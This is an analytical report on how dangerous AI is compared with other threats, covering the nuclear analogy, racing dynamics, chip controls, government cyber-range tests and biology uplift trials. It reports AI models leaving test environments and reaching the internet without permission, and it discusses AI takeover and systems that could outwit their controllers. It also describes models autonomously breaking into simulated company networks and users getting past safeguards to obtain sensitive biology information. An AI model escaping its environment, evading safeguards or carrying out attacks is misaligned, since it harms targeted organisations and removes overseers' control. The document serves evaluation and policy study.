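The AI of 2026 has done far less harm than any other threat in the table. Two experts reached a similar view in a 2026 article for the American journal Foreign Affairs. The Russian version, Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta left their test environments and gained access to the internet without permission. It adds that these incidents have not so far caused large-scale damage and that their significance is still ambiguous.

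The case for a high ranking therefore depends on projected harm, some of which already appears elsewhere in the table. If an AI helps a terrorist release a plague, the deaths also count as deaths from terrorism and from a biological weapon. AI's contribution is the increase in risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI raises the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people from 1% to 3% a decade. It then adds 200,000 expected deaths a decade to the 100,000 expected without it.

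Whether AI raises the chance at all was still disputed in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, thought it uncertain whether the risk of AI helping unskilled people build such weapons was real or hypothetical. They also pointed out that a larger supply of physics PhDs makes these weapons easier to acquire, yet governments don't regulate advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison is a little unfair, because a doctorate takes years and few people finish one, while a company can give millions access to a model in a day.

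A takeover by the AI itself has no counterpart among the older threats. It would justify Amodei's "possibly ever" more clearly than any other part of his case, but it also has the least evidence.

Governments may get less clear warning of a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field, than they got of the first Soviet nuclear bomb. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, makes this comparison with 1949, when paper filters on British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test within days or weeks. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the US nuclear monopoly was over. There is no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Governments may not know when a rival's system has begun to improve itself, and people may take some time to agree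 that a system is superintelligent. An advisor could have years of warnings from scientists and still not know when to act on them.

Defence against AI would work differently too. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy describes second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one, as central to nuclear deterrence. The threat of retaliation works on leaders who have cities to lose and know that their enemy can identify them. It might deter a government from attacking with AI, and some strategists would also deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. But threatening retaliation is much less useful against an anonymous criminal, and nobody knows what losses a misaligned AI would try to avoid.

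However, most of the leading AI developers are companies under the jurisdiction of the states they might endanger. A government can inspect these companies' systems and forbid their release while people can still control them, and it can cut off a data center's electricity. Governments threatened by the Axis powers or the Soviet Union had no such options.

### The nuclear analogy

People compare AI with nuclear weapons more often than with any other threat in the table. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero list some examples in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk called AI a significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),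 which inspects nuclear facilities. The director of the CIA has also used the analogy. Amodei recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist who foresaw the bomb and tried to limit its dangers. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but the nuclear comparison appears to have become the dominant one.

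People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may mean that AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war, that governments could control AI in the ways they have controlled nuclear weapons, or both. Most scholarly work on the comparison concerns the second claim.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and policy reports, and left out any that mentioned the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory. She sorted the works by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

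Works on the early years of nuclear weapons mostly contain warnings. Szilard tried to persuade physicists to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, with limited or ambiguous success, and Soviet spies later infiltrated the American bomb project. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't plan to leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because ideas would leak and rivals would be too close behind. Several works also study the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have owned all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* points out that China has recently read calls for an AI slowdown in much the same way.

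Scholars have been especially critical of an "IAEA for AI". Hatz reports that most analyses of the idea stress how hard it would be to monitor software that changes quickly and runs almost anywhere, and that the IAEA itself has had trouble enforcing its rules. Scholars of domestic regulation are more optimistic. They borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations, whose operators must show in advance that risks are below a set level, and from laws on who pays after a nuclear accident.

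Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that many of its uses don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be very similar. Nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, examples of policies that failed, and proof that serious people once considered very radical policies. Finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also useful. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show whether AI is as dangerous as the bomb. The works she reviewed often assume from the start that AI could be catastrophic and cite this as their reason for choosing the nuclear case, so the 43 works that make the comparison can't be counted as findings that the threats are equal.

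### Racing

Defenders of the analogy find one of their clearest parallels in the race between rivals who would all be safer if they slowed down. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, describes it with two models from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. In each, two players choose between racing and slowing down. Each player's favourite outcome is to race while the other slows down, and the next best is for both to slow down. The models differ in which outcome is worst:

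| Game | Worst outcome for a player | Best reply to a rival who is certain to race |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | To slow down while the rival races | Race |
| Chicken | Both race | Slow down |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race even though each would prefer that both slow down. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and Kluth thinks this happened during the Cold War. He thinks the game of Chicken is a better model for AI. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, imagined two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither would strike one on purpose, but each could frighten the other by making an accident more likely.

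The AI race resembles different games depending on what the players fear most. Kluth quotes Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which fits the Prisoner's Dilemma because it implies that coming second is the disaster. A leader who thought that an uncontrolled race might end in extinction would be playing Chicken, and would have a reason to slow down even if the other side did not. The two sides may fear different outcomes, and a leader who fears extinction is at a disadvantage against one who fears only defeat.

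Few of the scholars in Hatz's review call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons. The others prefer "technology race", and some also draw on features of commercial competition. In one model she describes, spending more on safety can raise the risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems earlier. Competition in that model is also particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

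### Uranium and chips

The analogy with nuclear weapons is most useful to policymakers if AI has an equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium, which every nuclear weapon needs and few countries can make. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate because a few companies dominate their production. Nvidia dominates their design, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones. TSMC relies on machines from a single supplier, ASML in the Netherlands.

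Horowitz and Kahn don't think chips are scarce enough to limit the spread of AI the way nuclear material limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China despite export controls, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given result, whereas nobody has found a way to build a nuclear bomb without nuclear material. In their view, export controls can delay the spread of a technology but can't prevent it permanently.

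Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, favour controls on chips but accept some of these limits. Chips are harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Sastry and colleagues also see no nuclear parallel to the release of a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the enormous computing power it took to train it. Mauricio Baker, another of Hatz's sources, is more hopeful. He argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than some nuclear verification that states have already managed, if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. This could work for the largest training projects, which need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, but it would do little about models that people have already copied.

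### Where AI differs from the bomb

AI is a general-purpose technology, and Horowitz and Kahn think this alone makes the analogy with nuclear weapons misleading. Nuclear fission has a few important uses, of which weapons matter most to governments, while AI has thousands of uses, most of them harmless. A government that controlled AI as strictly as plutonium would also restrict its use in medicine, accounting and translation.

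They also distinguish between having a technology and having the best version of it. Even a crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. AI, like engines or aircraft, becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves, so a state with last year's model is only somewhat weaker than one with this year's. They concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Amodei's thought experiment is about AI of roughly that kind, so their argument is much stronger against comparing the AI of 2025 to a nuclear weapon than against his claim about the future.

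AI also differs from the atomic bomb in who controls it. As Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes, the United States government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science. Private companies lead the development of AI, even as officials call for a new Manhattan Project. Gibbons compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. A launch could kill people within half an hour, while any harm from releasing a model comes later, when other people use it maliciously on a large scale. She thinks the analogy is useful because it draws attention to how much depends on a few individuals. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and she sees similar concern about the power of the people who run AI companies.

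AI models can also spread in a way that nuclear weapons can't. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the Foreign Affairs article, notes that inspectors can track and count the materials for a bomb, while people can copy, transfer and adapt a model. Gibbons quotes the article's remark that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a capability.

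AI has also caused no disaster comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. The two experts argue in *Foreign Affairs* that the use of atomic bombs in 1945 turned fear into political action, and that recent AI incidents are too remote from most people's lives to do the same. This difference affects how governments are likely to respond more than how dangerous AI is, but it also makes the danger harder to prove, because much of the agreement about nuclear weapons came from seeing what they had done.

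The last difference is that an AI system, unlike a bomb, may have aims of its own. The Modern War Institute observes that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, whereas AI safety may also require controlling a system that can outwit the people in charge of it.

Most of these differences are reasons to doubt that the policies used to control nuclear weapons would work for AI, but they do little to show that AI is less dangerous. Easy copying, private ownership and aims of its own would all make a dangerous AI harder to control than a bomb. Only two differences clearly suggest that AI is a smaller threat than nuclear weapons: most uses of AI are harmless, and its value increases gradually. Amodei could therefore be right about the size of the threat even if critics of the analogy are right that AI needs different policies.

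### Luck

The two experts writing in *Foreign Affairs* object that the analogy overstates what nuclear governance achieved. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA deserve only part of the credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland did so largely because of the cost, and Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian programs. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to build it anyway. The world also avoided nuclear war partly by chance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and Washington planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing the full extent of the nuclear forces there.

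The historian Adam Tooze makes a broader version of this complaint in *Against historic normalization* (2026). He argues that people who look to history in a frightening time usually choose stories that turned out well. The nuclear arms race is one of them, because governments managed it and the West won the Cold War. Comparing AI with the arms race therefore reassures people even if no one says that things will be fine.

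If the world avoided nuclear war partly by luck, the nuclear threat was worse than the absence of such a war suggests. AI would then have to be more dangerous to count as the gravest threat in a century. Luck would also weaken the argument that humanity will cope with AI because it coped with nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear winter

*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, suggests that AI resembles the uncertain chain of consequences in a nuclear winter more than it resembles the nuclear explosions. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, temperatures fall, and crops fail in countries that were never bombed. Disinformation, polarisation and fake images are already weakening trust and democratic debate, while commentators look ahead to a machine takeover. The essay also warns that treating AI as an all-or-nothing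 danger may encourage the kind of thinking that drove the most dangerous parts of the arms race.

The comparison describes well how harm might spread, but it is less reliable as a measure of how large the harm would be. Some researchers estimate that famine after a full-scale nuclear war could kill billions of people, and nothing so far suggests that disinformation will kill on that scale. Nuclear winter would also follow from an identifiable decision to start a war. The social harms CISAC describes don't begin with such a decision, so a government couldn't prevent them by deterring anyone. They are closer to the economic and indirect effects that Amodei worries about but doesn't class as security risks.

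### The case for keeping the analogy

People can defend the nuclear comparison without claiming that AI is a bomb. Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI belongs beside nuclear weapons rather than electricity or the Industrial Revolution because of its systemic risks, the brinkmanship of its early years and the weakness of the institutions around it. The comparison at least prepares people for a sudden and irreversible mistake better than treating AI as just another useful invention would. The Modern War Institute adds the practical reason that nuclear deterrence theory is the richest body of thought in strategic studies on how rivals can live with mutual vulnerability, manage crises and avoid escalation.

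The motives of the people involved are also similar. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Rhodes's history for the reasons scientists built a weapon they thought could wipe out humanity. The reasons he found sounded much like those of AI developers today, and he concluded that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* compares the wider situation to 1945, when scientists warned of catastrophe, officials promised prosperity and rival powers would not slow down. These parallels are persuasive about how people behave around a dangerous technology, but they don't establish how dangerous AI is, since people could race just as hard to build something that turned out to be manageable.

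Some specialists who stress the limits of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons still find part of it useful. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) argues that people trying to verify limits on AI can learn from the long and difficult history of nuclear verification, including the need to avoid worst-case thinking. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) add that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

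### A pandemic or a hostile power?

In some ways, the threat from AI is more like a pandemic than a bomb. A dangerous model that people could freely download would spread by copying, as a virus does, and its developer could not recall it. The harm would come from many places at once, so thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities would have to protect themselves, and early action would be far cheaper than late action. The comparison best suits misuse by individuals, especially since an AI-assisted biological attack could itself cause a pandemic. It is less helpful for deciding what to do, because governments that want to limit AI, unlike those fighting a virus, have to give up something valuable and face companies and voters who want to keep it. AI could also study the people trying to stop it, which a virus cannot do.

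Amodei chose the comparison with a hostile power, and it suits his other fears better. States bargain, deceive, plan for years and respond to what their enemies do, as a capable misaligned AI might. If the danger is a government that uses AI to dominate others, the precedent is a rearming state such as Germany in the 1930s. Other countries could see Germany growing stronger but disagreed about its aims until very late. But a foreign enemy exists whether or not its neighbours approve, whereas laws and customers can still affect what AI companies build.

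A paper on OpenAI's website suggests that the closest precedent may be the early Cold War as a whole, when a range of powerful new technologies changed how states thought about security. It also mentions much older inventions, such as the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to let sailors work out their longitude. Although the chronometer was never a weapon and its makers designed it for merchant ships, it also transformed naval warfare. Countries that had been safe from European navies soon became vulnerable, though no specific date marked the change.

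## Controlled tests of cyber and biological capability

People who fear that AI could cause mass harm most often mention cyberattacks and biological weapons. Researchers can partly test both fears, by letting an AI attack a network built for the purpose and by asking untrained people to attempt laboratory work with and without AI. In 2026 the cyber tests showed large and rapid gains in AI capability, while the main laboratory trial found little benefit from AI.

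### A simulated attack on a company network

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers research on more than 30 systems. AISI's simpler cyber tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

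Each challenge tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker begins with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

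In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the first results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. AISI later gave its score as three of ten.

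Ten attempts are too few to reveal small differences. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds six times could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. So the newer Mythos Preview may have been no better at The Last Ones than the older one, although its success on Cooling Tower suggests it was better.

### Doubling times

AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, then calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes.

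In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI does not know whether they are part of a faster trend.

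The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem, since only six take an expert eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so it is unclear from these tasks how much longer a task it could manage. AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each attempt, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do, but only on self-contained exercises like AISI's own.

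### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy was built without a deliberate route to the goal, and it has stronger controls and software that detects attacks automatically. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

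On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved this cyber range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts that complete the table below.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
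| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%, so this result is much more reliable than the spring results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours.

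Both models worked out how to proceed by forming hypotheses, running experiments and making their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range. This bears on Amodei's claim because the geniuses he describes are supposed to make discoveries, and a model that only repeated well-known attacks would be weak evidence of what such geniuses could do.

However, a mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside world, although they still had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several other limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one set of Windows protections, the systems lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations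 rely on.

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. This reasonably describes the models' skill, since a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the results. But the findings are not a minimum for what the models could do to a real organisation, because the configuration error and the missing defences made this network easier to attack.

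### What a range lacks

The most important thing missing from these ranges is human defenders. A real intruder has to avoid notice for hours or days while security staff look for unusual activity, cut off machines and change passwords. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but nobody was watching it.

Another test suggests that this gap matters. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, and reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real, current software and devices with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on separate tasks that tested evading detection, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. If those tasks are a fair measure, the newer model is much better at finding ways into systems but about the same at staying hidden. Astra also failed every challenge in the most difficult category, and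 Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A country's defences are also much more varied than one company's. An electricity grid or an army has many networks of different ages and designs, some not connected to the internet, and staff can sometimes run equipment by hand when the computers fail. An attacker who has broken into one network has to start again with the next. This variety is also a weakness, because some of the networks will be badly maintained. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

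Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

Breaking into a network is also only part of causing mass harm. The model succeeded on Zero Energy once it obtained an administrator's credential. An attacker who wanted to kill people would then have to use that control to cause physical damage, and keep the damage going while engineers tried to repair it. Cooling Tower comes closest to testing whether a model can cause physical damage, but no one was trying to stop the model in that test.

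### What a "Critical" rating means

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

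OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, stated that the company could not rule out that Astra had critical capabilities. When OpenAI released the model in September, it went further and stated that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

Outside evidence partly supports that judgement. The Romanian site CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* that the models' behaviour on the British range supports the rating, and that behaviour resembles the definition's new attacks from a general goal. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, which is harder to reconcile with the rating. The disagreement may arise because "hardened" can describe both a small simulated company with good controls and a system that experts have spent years protecting.

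OpenAI rated what Astra could do with suitable tools and access, so even a correct rating would not mean that the model had harmed anyone or was about to. The public version refuses many requests to use those capabilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, although an attacker can ask more than once.

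### People using AI for cyberattacks

A range tests what AI can do alone, but measuring uplift, or how much AI helps people, requires human volunteers. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run such a trial between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, with about half of the participants using AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

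Most differences between the groups were too small to be statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical people. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Refusals also hindered the people using AI, half of whom had at least one request turned down.

RAND published these results in late May and showed by late June that they were out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, on the same challenges, using models available in April. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Its operators gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and otherwise intervened only when programs froze.

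This follow-up had no human control group, so it did not measure uplift. That matters little when an agent can carry out the whole attack, because the user's skill then hardly affects the outcome. The earlier result was accurate for chatbots in 2025, but within months it was a poor guide to what agents could do. The same could happen in biology, though an agent cannot take over laboratory work as easily, because a person or machine has to handle the materials.

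### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off.

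The volunteers worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers told the volunteers what to achieve but not how, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

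Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI slightly lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. They estimated about an 85% chance that AI gave some benefit. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they did not finish.

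Experts had expected AI to help much more. The researchers planned the trial assuming that AI would raise the completion rate from about 19% to 40%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology and 30 people with outstanding forecasting records. The respondents forecast completion rates of around 12% without AI and 27% with it.

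These expectations were reasonable given how well AI did on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post by one of the trial's authors. In the laboratory, AI gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and novices could not always tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone perform a delicate procedure probably teaches things that a written answer leaves out.

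A second experiment involved no physical work, only biology problems that could be solved at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 95% interval was 2.63 to 6.87, so there is little doubt that AI helped. AI working alone often did better than the novices using it. About 90% of the novices with AI had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

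Together, the two experiments suggest that in 2025 AI could supply a lot of the knowledge an untrained person lacks, but not much of the practical skill.

### Why the laboratory result does not settle the matter

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, due to AI, in the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is good evidence against a huge benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

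The models have changed a great deal since the trial, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Newer ones may be better at checking genetic sequences, which was a common source of errors in the trial, or at judging from a photograph whether cells are healthy. Automated laboratories could eventually do some of the handling. It is hard to guess how much difference this would make to a novice working by hand.

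Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with a few years of training can already recognise a bad answer, ask better questions and carry out the routine steps. AI might therefore help them past the one step where their project would otherwise have failed, even if it does little for a complete beginner. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, failed with biological weapons even though some of its members had scientific training. A trial with graduate students would better test how much AI helps people with such training, but it would be more dangerous to run and to publish.

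Some features of the experiment made the work easier than a real attack. The volunteers were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, whereas a terrorist would have to obtain both and work in secret. A terrorist would also have to combine the separate tasks into one project and then produce and release something dangerous, none of which the trial involved. On the other hand, a determined group could take years instead of eight weeks. Five people completed the core tasks using only the internet, so some of the risk existed before chatbots.

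### How developers judge biological risk

AI companies have to decide on safeguards before this evidence exists. Anthropic distinguishes known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones and sets a higher threshold for the novel ones. In 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against help with such weapons because it could no longer rule out that its best model would give serious assistance. It described this step as a precaution.

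Anthropic went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, judging that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. This is compatible with the laboratory trial, because its 77 volunteers had almost no laboratory experience and were very different from a well-resourced group.

Governments have decades of experience with known agents and, in some cases, vaccines or drugs against them. A novel agent could spread in ways that nobody has prepared for and might cause more deaths than any past weapon. Amodei's "possibly ever" would be easier to defend if AI made such agents possible, but his company says its models have not reached that point.

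A precautionary rating and the safeguards that come with it do not prove that a model is dangerous. If a company thinks there is a one in five chance that its model would give a terrorist serious help, it would be sensible to add safeguards, even though the model probably would not help much. Developers also rate their own models, and they have reasons to err in both directions, because a high rating makes a product sound powerful but limits who can buy it. Outside tests such as AISI's are therefore stronger evidence, but there are far fewer of them for physical work in biology than for hacking.

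### Attack and defence

Somebody could also repair any flaw that an AI finds. Irregular is reporting the flaws Astra discovered, including one in a widely used database, to the people responsible for the affected products. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes two British pilot schemes in which officials used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that measure only attack leave out this help to defenders, so a rising score on a cyber range does not by itself mean that a country has become less secure.

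Defenders have some advantages. A software company can search its own code for flaws before selling it, and one fix can protect millions of customers. But each customer has to install the fix, and an attacker needs to find only one who hasn't. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old internet-facing systems that they cannot update. This will be hard for a hospital whose scanner runs on software that the manufacturer no longer supports.

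The companies that own the most capable models can give defenders access first, but the head start is short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares these closed models with ones that anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model in mid-2026, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. People can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Haigh expects downloadable models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027.

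Defenders have far less scope to respond quickly to a released disease than to a cyberattack. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, so a more intelligent designer would have saved very little. AI could speed up other steps, such as spotting an outbreak in hospital records, but people would still have to make and distribute the vaccine.

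Biological defence therefore depends more on preparation. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation, which would help against new diseases. None of these measures requires AI, and a government that has neglected them will not be able to catch up quickly after an attack. Attackers' physical preparations are also slow, which gives the police some time to find them.

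### The comparison with weapons of mass destruction

Governments generally use the term "weapons of mass destruction" for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not for cyberattacks. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by one American government estimate, but it has no confirmed death toll. Computers can be rebuilt, and most of the companies it hit were working again within weeks.

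AI could make such attacks much more frequent. At the median cost of a successful run on Zero Energy, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. Thousands of simultaneous break-ins at hospitals, banks and power companies could cause a national emergency, and some people would die. An advisor could reasonably rank that among the serious threats of 2026, especially now that AI agents have broken into real organisations as well as simulated ones. The death toll would still be far below hundreds of millions in a day, and nobody has used a cyber range to test whether a model could keep a country's essential services down while engineers tried to restore them.

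Biological weapons undoubtedly rank among the gravest threats, but it is unclear how much AI increases the number of people who could make them. The results of the only large laboratory trial are compatible with anything from no increase to a substantial one. The evidence for dangerous AI capability is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, although a cyberattack would probably kill fewer people than a biological attack, which might kill millions.

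Better experiments could narrow this gap. AISI plans a version of Zero Energy in which some runs begin properly outside the network, and has said it will build ranges with monitoring and a live response to attacks. In biology, the most useful next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and participants who already have some training.

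## Incidents in which AI systems exceeded their instructions or were used in attacks

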